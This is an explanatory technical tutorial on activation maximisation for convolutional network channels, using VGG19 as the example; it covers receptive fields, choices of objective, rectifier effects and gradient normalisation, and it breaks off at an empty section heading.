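# Activation maximisation for convolutional network channels: making the images and reading them

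## What a channel is, and what it means to maximise it

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying what one part of a trained neural network responds to. It searches for an input, usually an image, that makes that part respond strongly. The search typically starts from random noise and changes the pixels a little at a time in the direction that raises the response fastest. A person then inspects the resulting synthetic image for features such as stripes, fur or eyes. Many researchers call the technique feature visualisation. They have applied it mostly to convolutional neural networks, which are built for images, and within those mostly to channels.

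### How a convolutional layer produces a channel

A convolutional layer holds a set of small filters. Each filter is a block of numbers, called weights, learned in training. The layer places a filter over one patch of its input, multiplies each weight by the input number beneath it, sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. It then moves the filter along by a step and repeats the calculation.

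Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, works this through on a 3×3 input that holds the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order. The filter is 2×2, with weights 0 and 1 above 2 and 3. At the top left corner it covers 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the sum is 0×0 + 1×1 + 3×2 + 4×3 = 19. The three other positions give 25, 37 and 43, and these four numbers form a 2×2 grid. (Mathematicians would call the operation cross-correlation, since true convolution flips the filter first. The layer learns its filters from data, so the flip makes no difference to what it can compute.)

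A second example in the same chapter uses a filter that detects only vertical edges. The image is white (1) at both sides and black (0) in the middle, and the filter is two weights side by side, 1 and −1. Where two neighbouring pixels are equal, the result is 0. Where white gives way to black, the result is 1, and where black gives way to white, it is −1. When the image is turned on its side, its edges run horizontally and the filter returns 0 everywhere.

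The sum then passes through a rectifier, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Applied to the edge filter's output, it would keep the response to the white-to-black edge and erase the response to the black-to-white one. To detect both, a network has to learn a second filter with the signs reversed.

Colour images have three numbers per pixel, and deeper layers receive hundreds of numbers at each position. A filter always covers the full depth of its input. In Johnson's (2019) example, a 5×5 filter on a colour image has 3×5×5 = 75 weights, and each placement yields a single number. One filter therefore produces one flat grid of responses, however deep the input. This grid is called a channel, or feature map. A unit is the channel's response at one position. All the units in a channel apply the same weights, each at a different position on the image.

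The literature uses these words inconsistently. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, and the textbook chapter *Learned Features* applies "unit" to anything from a single neuron to an entire layer. The distinction between unit and channel matters because maximising a unit's response at one position is a different task from maximising a channel's average over the whole grid.

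### The layout of VGG19

VGG19 is a convenient network for illustrating the method because its design is regular. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) measured how depth affects accuracy by adding layers while holding the other design choices fixed. VGG19 is the deepest of their networks, with 16 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input. They trained it to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, using the 1.3 million training images of the ImageNet challenge.

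Every filter in the network is 3×3 and moves one pixel at a time. A filter centred on a border pixel would extend past the edge of the input, so each layer first adds a one-pixel margin (zeros, in the usual software). This keeps the grid of responses the same size as the input grid. A rectifier follows each convolution.

The grid shrinks only at the five pooling layers, which divide the convolutional layers into five blocks. Max-pooling cuts each channel into 2×2 squares and keeps the largest number in each, which halves the width and height. The number of channels doubles after each pooling step until it reaches 512.

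| Block | Convolutional layers | Channels per layer | Grid, 224×224 image | Grid, 256×256 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224×224 | 256×256 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112×112 | 128×128 |
| 3 | 4 | 256 | 56×56 | 64×64 |
| 4 | 4 | 512 | 28×28 | 32×32 |
| 5 | 4 | 512 | 14×14 | 16×16 |

That makes 5,504 channels in the convolutional part. Software libraries name the layers by block and position, so block4_conv1 is the first convolutional layer of the fourth block. Three pooling steps come before it, shrinking a 256×256 image to 128, then 64, then 32 positions a side. The layer has 512 filters, so its output is a 32×32 grid with 512 channels, each containing 1,024 units. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code*, a small 2021 program that runs activation maximisation on VGG19, gives the same shape in a code comment as (1, 32, 32, 512), where the leading 1 is the number of images. Each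 filter in this layer spans all 256 channels from block 3, so it has 3×3×256 = 2,304 weights. Nobody can tell what pattern a filter detects by looking at its weights, because there are so many and they apply to other channels rather than to pixels.

A 256×256 image works even though Simonyan and Zisserman trained the network on 224×224 images, because the convolutional layers can process a grid of any size. Only the fully connected layers need a fixed number of inputs, and a channel in block 4 does not depend on them. In the TensorFlow software library, *vgg19.py*, the file that builds the network, accepts other image sizes, down to 48 pixels a side, when the user leaves out the fully connected layers.

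### The receptive field

Only a patch of the input image can affect a unit in block 4. This patch is the unit's receptive field, a term from neurophysiology that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel used in their experiments on the visual cortex.

In the first layer of VGG19, a unit's receptive field is the 3×3 patch of pixels under the filter. A unit in the second layer takes input from a 3×3 square of first-layer units, whose overlapping patches together cover 5×5 pixels. A third such layer would extend this to 7×7. Simonyan and Zisserman chose stacks of small filters partly because three 3×3 layers cover the same 7×7 patch as a single layer of 7×7 filters, but with three rectifiers instead of one and, if each layer has *C* channels, 27*C*² weights instead of 49*C*².

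Pooling speeds the growth up, since after each halving a step of one position in the grid corresponds to twice as many pixels. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for networks like VGG19 that have a single path from input to output. With *k* for a layer's filter width and *s* for its stride (the number of positions that the filter moves at each step), the width of the receptive field after *L* layers is

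$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i .$$

The receptive field starts at 1 pixel wide, and each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all the layers before it. In VGG19, the first two convolutions add 2 pixels each and the first pooling layer adds 1, which gives 6. The next convolution, block2_conv1, comes after a stride of 2, so it adds 4, and each of its units has a receptive field 10 pixels wide.

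Near the border of the image, part of the receptive field falls on the added margin instead of real pixels. The pixels inside the field also do not count equally, because a pixel near the centre can reach the unit by many more paths through the layers than one at the rim. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence falls off from the centre like a Gaussian, and that the part that matters in practice is only a fraction of the theoretical field.

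### The gradient with respect to the image

The response of a unit or channel depends on both the weights and the image. Training adjusts the weights using fixed images, while activation maximisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to increase the response.

Training changes the weights while keeping the images fixed. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answers are, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The training program moves every weight slightly against the gradient and repeats. Dive into Deep Learning trains the edge filter this way, using only the image and the desired output. Ten updates take the two weights from random values to 1.04 and −0.93, close to the 1 and −1 that generated the data.

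Activation maximisation starts where training ends. The weights are now frozen and the image is free. Write *a*(**x**) for the response that interests the researcher, as a function of the image **x**. The gradient of *a* with respect to **x** has one entry for every colour value of every pixel, 196,608 entries for a 256×256 image, and each entry gives the rate at which the response would rise if that value rose. Nguyen and colleagues write the basic update as

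$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = \mathbf{x}_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial a(\mathbf{x}_t)}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t},$$

where ε sets the length of the step. The plus sign makes this gradient ascent. Training subtracts its gradient because it wants the loss to fall.

Suppose the edge filter covers two pixels with values 0.6 and 0.5. Its response is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The gradient equals the filter's weights, 1 for the left pixel and −1 for the right. With a step size of 0.1, one step brightens the left pixel to 0.7 and darkens the right one to 0.4, which raises the response to 0.3. Repeated steps produce the white-to-black edge that the filter detects.

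Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, can also compute the gradient for a channel in block 4. The network is a chain of simple operations from pixels to response, and backpropagation works back through it one layer at a time. For activation maximisation, it continues until it reaches the pixels. At each rectifier, the gradient passes through where the input was positive and stops where it was negative. At each pooling square, it passes only to the largest of the four numbers. Where the gradient passes depends on the current image, so it is reliable only for a small change, and the program has to recompute it after every step.

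Training a network takes far more computation than maximising one of its channels. Simonyan and Zisserman needed two to three weeks to train one of the VGG networks on four graphics processors. The 2021 program finishes its ascent for one VGG19 channel in about a minute on a laptop without a graphics processor.

### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists were characterising cells by their preferred stimulus, the one that excites them most, before deep learning existed. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel recorded from a cat's visual cortex while showing the cat images, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at a certain position and angle. They had to find this stimulus by trying out images, but with an artificial network a researcher can compute the gradient and construct the image directly.

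Nguyen and colleagues credit the method in this form to Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. At that time it was common to display the first layer of a network, whose weights refer to pixels and so can be printed as small images. The deeper layers had no such display. One could search the dataset for the inputs that excite a deep unit most, but Erhan and colleagues saw difficulties with that: it is unclear how many examples to keep or how to combine them, and inspection does not easily show which part of an example caused the response. They pointed out that there was no need to restrict the search to the dataset at all. For a unit with activation *h* they looked for

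$$\mathbf{x}^* = \arg\max_{\|\mathbf{x}\| = \rho} h(\mathbf{x}),$$

the input that gives the highest activation among all inputs of a fixed norm ρ. (The norm is the overall size of the input, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values.)

Without such a limit, the activation has no maximum. A first-layer unit's activation is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias, so doubling the contrast of a pattern that excites the unit doubles the weighted sum. With the norm fixed, the best input for a first-layer unit is the unit's own weights, rescaled to norm ρ. Activation maximisation therefore gives the same picture of a first-layer unit that researchers were already getting by printing its weights. It also gives pictures for units in deeper layers, whose weights cannot be printed in this way.

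Their two networks were not convolutional. One was a deep belief net, a stack of three restricted Boltzmann machines (two-layer probabilistic networks), each trained on the output of the one below. The other was a stacked denoising autoencoder, in which every layer learns to reconstruct its input from a corrupted copy. Neither kind of training needs labelled images. Each hidden unit had its own weights, with no filter shared across positions, so the networks had single units to maximise but no channels. The units used a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, whereas VGG19 uses a rectifier. Erhan and colleagues maximised the sum that goes into the sigmoid.

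They used two sets of small greyscale images. The first had 2.5 million handwritten digits of 28×28 pixels, generated by a program that warped MNIST digits. The second had 100,000 patches of 12×12 pixels from photographs of natural scenes. For each unit in the second or third layer, they started from an image whose pixels were drawn at random between 0 and 1. They then repeatedly took a step along the gradient and rescaled the image to the average norm of the dataset, until the activation had more or less stopped rising. They used the same step length for all units in a layer.

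Erhan and colleagues ran the ascent from nine random starting points for each third-layer unit. Most of the nine runs ended at roughly the same pattern, with similar activation values. The researchers called this surprising. A third-layer unit's activation is a complicated function of the pixels, so there was good reason to expect many separate peaks, with the ascent reaching a different one from each starting point. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or the activation functions had fewer peaks than anyone had assumed. They also fed each finished pattern back into the network and recorded how strongly all the units responded. Most patterns excited their own unit much more than the other units.

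The patterns also looked recognisable. On digits, some third-layer units gave shapes resembling digits. On natural image patches, the deep belief net's second layer gave gratings, and the autoencoder's second and third layers included corner detectors. Erhan and colleagues had no objective measure of quality, so this part of their case depends on visual judgement.

The starting image had pixel values between 0 and 1, as the digits did, but afterwards only the norm was fixed, so single pixels could go negative or exceed 1. A footnote reports that results on digits got worse when the researchers kept all pixels between 0 and 1 throughout. They give no figures and no explanation, beyond remarking that a filter-like picture need not obey the same limits as an input image. A plausible reason is that only a negative value can mark a place where ink would lower the response.

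The method failed on larger patches of 20×20 pixels, where the ascent no longer converged to a single optimum. Erhan and colleagues suspected that digits and 12×12 patches are simple enough for the method to work and that larger images are not. But they also thought convolutional networks would probably make good pictures possible again, even for large inputs. In VGG19, the receptive field is already larger than these patches at the first layer of block 3, where it is 24 pixels wide.

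They were right about convolutional networks, but there was a complication they had not met with their small images. Ten years later, Nguyen and colleagues reported that ascents from different random images often converge to similar results in large image classifiers as well. But when only the activation guides the search, the result is often fine, high-frequency noise that strongly excites the unit but doesn't look like anything recognisable. In their example, one such image activates the "bell pepper" output of a classifier, which labels it a bell pepper, although no person would recognise one in it.

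## Choosing the quantity to maximise

Gradient ascent maximises a single number, called the objective, but a convolutional layer produces many. For a 256×256 image, block4_conv1 of VGG19 gives 32×32×512 = 524,288 responses. The researcher has to reduce these to one number, and different ways of doing so produce different images.

*Feature Visualization* (2017), an online article about GoogLeNet, lists the common objectives. Below, $h_{i,j,k}$ is the response of channel *k* at row *i* and column *j* of a layer with *H* rows and *W* columns, and $S_c$ is a classifier's score for class *c*.

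| Objective | Quantity to maximise | Use |
|---|---|---|
| One unit | $h_{i,j,k}$ | Finding the pattern that excites a filter at one position |
| Channel mean | $\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j} h_{i,j,k}$ | Finding what excites a filter across the whole image |
| Whole layer (DeepDream) | $\sum_{i,j,k} h_{i,j,k}^2$ | Exaggerating whatever a layer already responds to |
| Class score | $S_c$ | Finding what counts as evidence for a class |

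Maximising one unit changes only the pixels in its receptive field. In block4_conv1 this field is 68 pixels wide, so a unit near the centre of a 256×256 image depends on about 7% of the pixels, and the rest keep their starting values. The unit objective suits questions about a single pattern. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, for instance, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for a batch of images that all excite one unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible.

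The channel mean depends on every pixel. Its gradient is the average of the gradients of all 1,024 units in the channel, and since their receptive fields start 8 pixels apart, a pixel that is not near the border lies in about 70 of them. The researcher does not have to choose a position. Most of the images in *Feature Visualization* come from this objective, and *Native Objectives*, a manual page for the visualisation library Lucent, gives it as the default. Some programs take the sum instead of the mean, which scales the gradient up by a constant factor without changing its direction.

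### The best input for one linear unit

For a first-layer unit without its rectifier, the fixed-norm problem that Erhan and colleagues posed has an exact solution. The response is **w**·**x** + *b*, where **w** holds the filter's weights, *b* is the bias and **x** holds the pixels beneath the filter, with norm ρ. The dot product of two vectors is the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle θ between them, which gives

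$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b = \rho\,\|\mathbf{w}\|\cos\theta + b .$$

Only θ is left to choose. The cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when θ is zero, which means that **x** points in the same direction as **w**. The best input is therefore

$$\mathbf{x}^* = \rho\,\frac{\mathbf{w}}{\|\mathbf{w}\|},$$

a rescaled copy of the filter. For an edge filter with weights 1 and −1 and a norm of 1, this is the pair (0.71, −0.71), with a response of 1.41 if the bias is zero. The pair (1, 0) has the same norm but a response of only 1.

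If each pixel is instead limited to values between −1 and 1, with no limit on the norm, the best value is 1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. The picture still shows the sign of each weight but no longer its size. For example, a filter with weights 1 and −0.1 has the same best input, (1, −1), as a filter with weights 1 and −1.

### Class scores

An output of a classifier is a single unit with no grid, so there is nothing to average. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised such outputs, and to their knowledge nobody had done this before for a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Their network had five convolutional layers, and they had trained it on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For a class *c* they looked for the image *I* that maximises

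$$S_c(I) - \lambda\|I\|_2^2 .$$

The second term penalises the squared norm of the image, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This has the same effect as fixing the norm. If the score were linear, with weights **w**, the gradient of the whole expression would be **w** − 2λ*I*, which is zero at *I* = **w**/(2λ). The solution would again be a copy of the weights, and λ would control its contrast.

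Simonyan and colleagues began with an image of zeros, which was neutral because they had centred the training data on zero. They added the average training image to the finished result. The pictures were recognisable, and a single picture often combined several aspects of a class.

A classifier normally converts its scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_j \exp S_j} .$$

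Simonyan and colleagues maximised the score of a class rather than its probability, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Suppose all 1,000 scores start out equal, so every class has a probability of 0.001. If a change to the image lowers the other 999 scores by 10 and leaves the chosen class's score alone, the probability of the chosen class rises to about 0.96, even though the image contains no more evidence for it than before. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximising the probability, and found the results "not visually prominent". In their survey *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) recommend the score for the same reason.

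*Feature Visualization* also reports better images from the score, but is less sure why. Perhaps softmax is simply hard to optimise through. The gradient of the probability is

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial \mathbf{x}} = P_c\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \mathbf{x}} - \sum_j P_j\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial \mathbf{x}}\right),$$

and when the ascent starts at a probability of 0.001, the factor in front makes it very small. Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes that factor. The article's team tried an equivalent trick and saw no improvement over the raw probability, so a small gradient is probably not the whole explanation. They add that the probability becomes a sound objective when a generative model, a network that has learned to produce realistic images, restricts the search.

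There is also a reason to maximise the probability. Nguyen and colleagues point out that raising the score for "hartebeest" is likely to produce an image that strongly excites the "impala" output too, since the two antelopes look alike. The hartebeest output may not even be the highest. A researcher who wants to know what separates hartebeests from other animals should therefore maximise the probability or its logarithm. Nguyen and colleagues apply the same formula to hidden layers, with the other units of the layer in place of the other classes.

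Whichever version the researcher picks, the image can include things that appear alongside the class in photographs. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) made images for the class "dumbbell" and got dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They guessed that the network may never have been trained on a dumbbell without an arm holding it.

### A whole layer

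The same post introduced the technique now known as DeepDream. It usually starts from a photograph instead of noise, and the researcher chooses a whole layer instead of a single channel. If part of a cloud slightly resembles a bird, the units that detect birds respond weakly. The ascent changes the image to strengthen their response, which makes the cloud more like a bird, and after many steps a detailed bird appears.

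*Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, a code notebook for the technique, maximises the norm of a layer's responses. It sets the gradient at the layer equal to the responses themselves, which is the gradient of half the sum of their squares. A unit with a response of 3 therefore contributes three times as much to the change in the image as it would with a response of 1, so patterns that are already present grow fastest. This objective works as intended only on responses taken after a rectifier, because squaring would otherwise turn a strongly negative response into a large positive term.

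TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, a later tutorial, takes the mean response of each chosen layer and adds the means, so that a large layer does not outweigh a small one. It does not square the responses first, as some other DeepDream code does, so every response within a layer has the same weight, however strong it is.

Mordvintsev and colleagues used the layer objective to gauge how complex a layer's patterns are. Early layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and later ones produced whole objects. The layer objective is poorly suited to studying one channel, because hundreds of channels contribute to the image and the image doesn't show which one produced a given pattern.

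### Why the channel mean produces repeats

A small example shows what averaging does. A filter with weights −1 and +1 is applied along a row of pixels with values between −1 (black) and 1 (white). Its response at each position is the right pixel minus the left one, so it detects a step from dark to light. A row of *N* + 1 pixels, $x_0$ to $x_N$, has *N* positions.

Without a rectifier, the sum of the responses is

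$$(x_1 - x_0) + (x_2 - x_1) + \dots + (x_N - x_{N-1}) = x_N - x_0 .$$

Every pixel except the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The sum can be at most 1 − (−1) = 2, so the channel mean can be at most 2/*N*. Any row that begins black and ends white reaches this maximum, regardless of the pixels in between.

A rectifier sets the negative responses to zero, so they no longer cancel the positive ones. A single edge still has a mean of 2/*N*. Alternating black and white stripes have a response of 2 at every second position and 0 at the others, so their mean is 1 when *N* is even. No other row has a higher mean, because two neighbouring rectified responses never add up to more than 2. The results for nine pixels and eight positions are as follows.

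| Row of nine pixels | Responses before the rectifier | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edge: −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Even ramp from −1 to 1 | 0.25 at every position | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Stripes: −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1 | 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2, 2, −2 | 0 | 1 |

The gap widens with the size of the image. For a row of 257 pixels, the stripes score 128 times as much as the single edge.

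Gradient ascent produces such stripes from a row of random noise. A pixel brighter than both its neighbours has a positive gradient, one darker than both has a negative gradient, and all others have a gradient of zero. The ascent therefore turns the peaks white and the dips black and leaves the other pixels unchanged. About a third of the pixels in random noise are peaks, so the resulting irregular stripes have a mean of about 0.67.

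The filter detects one edge, but the image that maximises its channel mean is full of edges. Repetition in such an image is therefore not evidence that the channel detects a repeating texture. The channel may detect a single object part, which the image repeats because the mean rewards it at every position. Maximising a single unit as well is a simple check. For the edge filter, this gives one black pixel followed by one white pixel, with noise everywhere else.

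Deeper in a network, the copies can't be packed so neatly. Neighbouring units in block4_conv1 share most of their receptive fields, so a pattern that raises one unit's response may lower the next unit's, and the best image is a compromise. Repeats can also arise without averaging. Nguyen and colleagues describe images for the single "bell pepper" output unit that contain several scattered pieces of pepper instead of one whole pepper. They suggest that when the search changes pixels one by one, it can raise the response more easily by adding another local fragment than by arranging a coherent object.

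### Before or after the rectifier

For a single unit, the best image is the same whether we maximise the response before or after the rectifier, as long as the highest response is positive, because the rectifier never reverses the order of two responses. For the channel mean, the best image does depend on this choice, as the stripes show.

The cancellation in the striped example also happens in two dimensions. In an unrectified channel mean, each input position away from the border is multiplied once by every weight in the 3×3 filter, so only the sum of the nine weights matters for each input channel. In VGG19's first layer, the objective therefore depends only on the average amount of each colour, apart from border effects. With pixel values limited to a fixed range, the best image is a flat colour, even for an edge detector. In block4_conv1, the objective becomes a weighted sum of the means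 of the 256 channels below, so the arrangement of their patterns within the 3×3 square has no effect. The arrangement inside the filters of earlier layers still matters, because a rectifier follows each of them.

Taking the mean after the rectifier avoids this. The program in *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* does so, since TensorFlow's version of VGG19 builds the rectifier into each convolutional layer. The drawback is that a position with a negative response before the rectifier contributes no gradient. If the starting image leaves the channel silent at every position, the mean is zero, every entry of the gradient is zero and the ascent cannot begin. (A program that divides the gradient by its own size may then also run into a numerical error.)

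In the small example, this happens with a row that darkens evenly from left to right. All the responses are negative, and no small change to a pixel makes any of them positive, so the rectified mean and its gradient are both zero. Changing the row into stripes would raise the mean to 1, but a zero gradient provides no direction for getting there. The mean of the responses before the rectifier does have a gradient, but it is nonzero only at the two end pixels.

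izgzhen's (2018) copy of *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*, a notebook that visualises GoogLeNet channels, uses the responses before the rectifier for this reason. A comment in the code explains that the gradient is then non-zero even for features whose initial responses are negative. The cost, besides the lost arrangement, is that the mean now counts changes that the next layer never receives. Raising a response from −5 to −4 adds as much to the mean as raising another from 4 to 5, although the rectifier outputs zero for both −5 and −4.

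Another approach keeps the objective after the rectifier and alters the gradient. The software package visual adapts a method from Lucid, an earlier visualisation library. When a rectifier would make the gradient zero everywhere, the package lets the gradient through anyway, except where it would push a negative input lower still. It does this only for the first 16 steps, by which time the channel will ideally have begun to respond, and then uses the ordinary gradient.

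Negative inputs can hold back the search even when the gradient is not zero everywhere. Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization*, show this with a function that rectifies each pixel of an image and adds up the results. With pixel values between −1 and 1, a plain white image maximises the function. Gradient ascent brightens the pixels that start out positive but never changes the negative ones, so the final image is only partly white.

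A leaky rectifier, which multiplies negative inputs by a small slope instead of setting them to zero, handles that case, although the negative pixels brighten more slowly. But putting leaky rectifiers into a trained network changes its responses, so the images would describe a different network. Linse and colleagues therefore kept the ordinary rectifier for computing the responses and used the leaky slope only for the gradient. They tested this on the class outputs of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, and gave every step the same length. After 500 steps, the average response was about 330, compared with 300 for the ordinary gradient. When they also blurred and rotated the image slightly at each step, the averages were about 130 with the leaky gradient and 100 with the ordinary one.

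Linse and colleagues also judged the images cleaner, though only by eye. The slope needs to be chosen carefully, because at 0.3, far above the best range, animal faces appeared in images for the class "poncho". They speculate that part of the network specialises in faces and comes to dominate the altered gradient.

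## Running the ascent: starting image, gradient step and clamping

After choosing an objective, a researcher needs only a short loop to run the ascent. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* contains a complete one for VGG19. Its author wrote it around October 2021 as a course project and published it on LessWrong, a discussion forum. The program loads VGG19 without its fully connected layers and also drops every layer after the one under study. It then does the following:

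```
image ← 300 × 300 × 3 random whole numbers from 0 to 254
image ← image / 127.5 − 1

repeat 10 times:
    responses ← output of block4_conv1 for this image
    objective ← mean of the responses in channel 47
    gradient  ← gradient of the objective with respect to the image
    gradient  ← gradient / standard deviation of the gradient
    image     ← image + 0.1 × gradient
    image     ← image, with every value cut back to between −1 and 1

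show 255 × (image + 1) / 2 as whole numbers
```

Three pooling steps shrink each side of the image from 300 pixels to 150, then 75, then 37 (the last step ignores the leftover row and column). The objective is therefore the average of 37×37 = 1,369 responses. The image has 300×300×3 = 270,000 colour values, and the gradient has one entry for each.

### Following single colour values through the loop

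The second line of the program rescales the image so that black becomes −1 and white becomes 1. A colour value of 140, for example, becomes 140/127.5 − 1 = 0.10. Dividing the gradient by its standard deviation gives its entries a standard deviation of 1. Their average is usually close to zero, so a typical entry is about 1 or −1. With a step size of 0.1, such an entry changes its colour value by about 0.1, or about 13 levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Ten such steps in the same direction add up to 1, half the allowed range.

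Five invented cases show how much the outcome depends on the starting value and on the gradient.

| Start (0–255) | Start, rescaled | Normalised gradient | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Shown as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | −0.60 | 1 throughout | −0.50 | −0.10 | 0.40 | 178 |
| 140 | 0.10 | 1 throughout | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 255 |
| 51 | −0.60 | 3 throughout | −0.30 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 255 |
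| 204 | 0.60 | −0.3 throughout | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 165 |
| 204 | 0.60 | 1 and −1 in turn | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 204 |

The value with a gradient of 3 reaches the upper limit at the sixth step, and the last four steps don't change it. The value whose gradient keeps changing sign ends where it began. Real gradients fall between these cases, because the program recomputes them after every step. If the sign of a gradient entry were random each time, ten steps would typically move the value by only 0.1×√10 ≈ 0.32.

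TensorFlow's DeepDream tutorial uses almost the same update, with a step size of 0.01 and 100 steps. The typical total is again 1, but the tutorial recomputes the gradient ten times as often over that distance, which makes it more accurate but slower.

### The starting image

The 2021 program starts from noise that spans the whole range from black to white. This noise has a standard deviation of 0.58 on the rescaled values, while the pattern that the ascent adds can reach about 1. Where the gradient is small, pixels keep their random starting values, so the finished image contains coloured speckle unrelated to the channel.

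Other programs start close to a flat grey. *Visualizing what convnets learn* (Chollet, 2020), an example for the Keras library, uses noise between −0.125 and 0.125 on the same scale from −1 to 1, an eighth of the 2021 program's noise. The typical total movement is nearly the same, so the pattern can end up about 13 times as strong as the noise, compared with 1.7 times in the 2021 program. A notebook excerpt copied by solaris33 (2017) starts with values between 100 and 101 on the 0–255 scale, which is almost no noise.

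If the starting image is completely flat, all units in a channel receive the same input, except those near the border, and so they respond equally. In block4_conv1 the gradient then repeats every 8 pixels, the distance between neighbouring receptive fields, and at first the ascent can only build a pattern with that repeat. The border soon breaks this symmetry. A pixel's gradient depends on other pixels up to 67 positions away, so the border's influence reaches the centre of a 300-pixel image within about three steps. One run of the 2021 program, using the InceptionV3 network, also started from a black image and produced a detailed picture. Every value in a black image is already at the lower limit, so the first step could only brighten it.

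### Why raw gradients differ in size

Without the division, no single step size would suit all channels, partly because the objective averages over a channel's units. In a 256×256 image, a pixel away from the border affects 9 of the 65,536 units in a first-layer channel (0.014%). It affects about 70 of the 1,024 units in a block4_conv1 channel (7%), a share about 500 times as large.

The gradient's size also depends on the channel's depth, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the weights of every layer between the channel and the pixels. These multiplications can make the gradient much larger or much smaller, and depth alone is not enough to predict which.

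A third reason is that the scale of a channel's responses is partly arbitrary. Suppose someone multiplies one filter's weights and bias by 10, and divides by 10 the weights that the next layer applies to that channel. Multiplying a rectifier's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so the two changes cancel and the network classifies every photograph as before. But the channel's responses and their gradient are now ten times as large. The raw size of a gradient therefore doesn't indicate how far the image should move.

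For an early layer, the raw gradient can be tiny. Suppose a first-layer filter has weights between −1 and 1 and is applied to a 300×300 image. Each pixel affects at most nine of the 90,000 units being averaged, so no entry of the gradient exceeds 0.0001 in magnitude. Ten raw steps with a step size of 0.1 would change a colour value by at most 0.0001. One level on the 0–255 scale corresponds to 0.0078, so the finished image would look the same as the starting noise.

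According to a comment in the code that solaris33 copied, the division is meant to let one step size work for different layers and networks. *Interpreting what ConvNets learn*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, similarly explains that the division keeps the changes to the image within the same range.

### What normalising leaves unchanged

The program divides all 270,000 entries of the gradient by the same positive number, which changes the length of the step but not its direction. For example, dividing entries of 0.006, −0.003 and 0.001 by 0.003 gives 2, −1 and about 0.33, so the entries keep their signs and relative sizes.

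Normalised ascent can still follow a different path from raw gradient ascent, because a step of a different length ends at a different image, with a different gradient. The difference is easiest to see near a peak, where raw gradients shrink towards zero, so the steps get shorter and the ascent settles. Normalised steps stay the same length and can keep overshooting the peak. For example, if the objective is −*x*² and *x* starts at 0.25, normalised steps of 0.1 lead to 0.15, 0.05, −0.05, 0.05 and so on, never reaching the peak at zero. Ten steps from random noise rarely get close enough to a peak for this to matter, but a long run may need a step size that decreases over time.

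Dividing each entry of the gradient by its own size changes the gradient's direction, because every entry becomes 1 or −1. This gives the best step if the only rule is that no colour value may move by more than a fixed amount. Each value then moves by the full amount, even if it has almost no effect on the channel. *Feature Visualization* compares this direction with the gradient's original direction and finds that it adds more high-frequency patterns to the image. The article's images come from Adam, an optimisation method that divides each entry by a running estimate of that entry's size, and so changes the direction as well as the length. They took 2,560 steps with a step size of 0.05, which is not comparable with the 2021 program's 0.1 because the steps were in coordinates other than pixels.

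Changing how the gradient passes through the rectifiers also changes its direction, as with the leaky slope that Linse and colleagues used. *Pulling Back the Curtain on ReLU Networks* (2025) attributes much of the noise in gradients to the rectifier's abrupt switch between on and off. It substitutes a softer switch, only when computing the gradient, which reduces the influence of weakly excited units. On several ImageNet networks, plain gradient ascent on pixels then quickly produced features that were easy to interpret.

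The same paper describes a network with rectifiers as piecewise affine. Every response is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant within any region of image space where no rectifier switches on or off and, in VGG19, the maximum in each pooling square stays at the same position. The gradient is exact for a step of any length within one region, but it no longer applies once the step crosses into another.

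There is a simple way to test whether a step is too long. Let *g* be the raw gradient with *n* entries, σ its standard deviation and ε the step size. If the gradient stayed exact over the whole step and its average were zero, the objective would rise by

$$\Delta a \approx \sum_i g_i \cdot \frac{\epsilon\, g_i}{\sigma} = \epsilon\, n\, \sigma .$$

With the 2021 program's settings, this is 27,000 times the standard deviation of the gradient. If the objective rises by much less than that, either the step has crossed too many boundaries or the pixel limits have blocked part of it.

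### Standard deviation, L2 norm and mean absolute value

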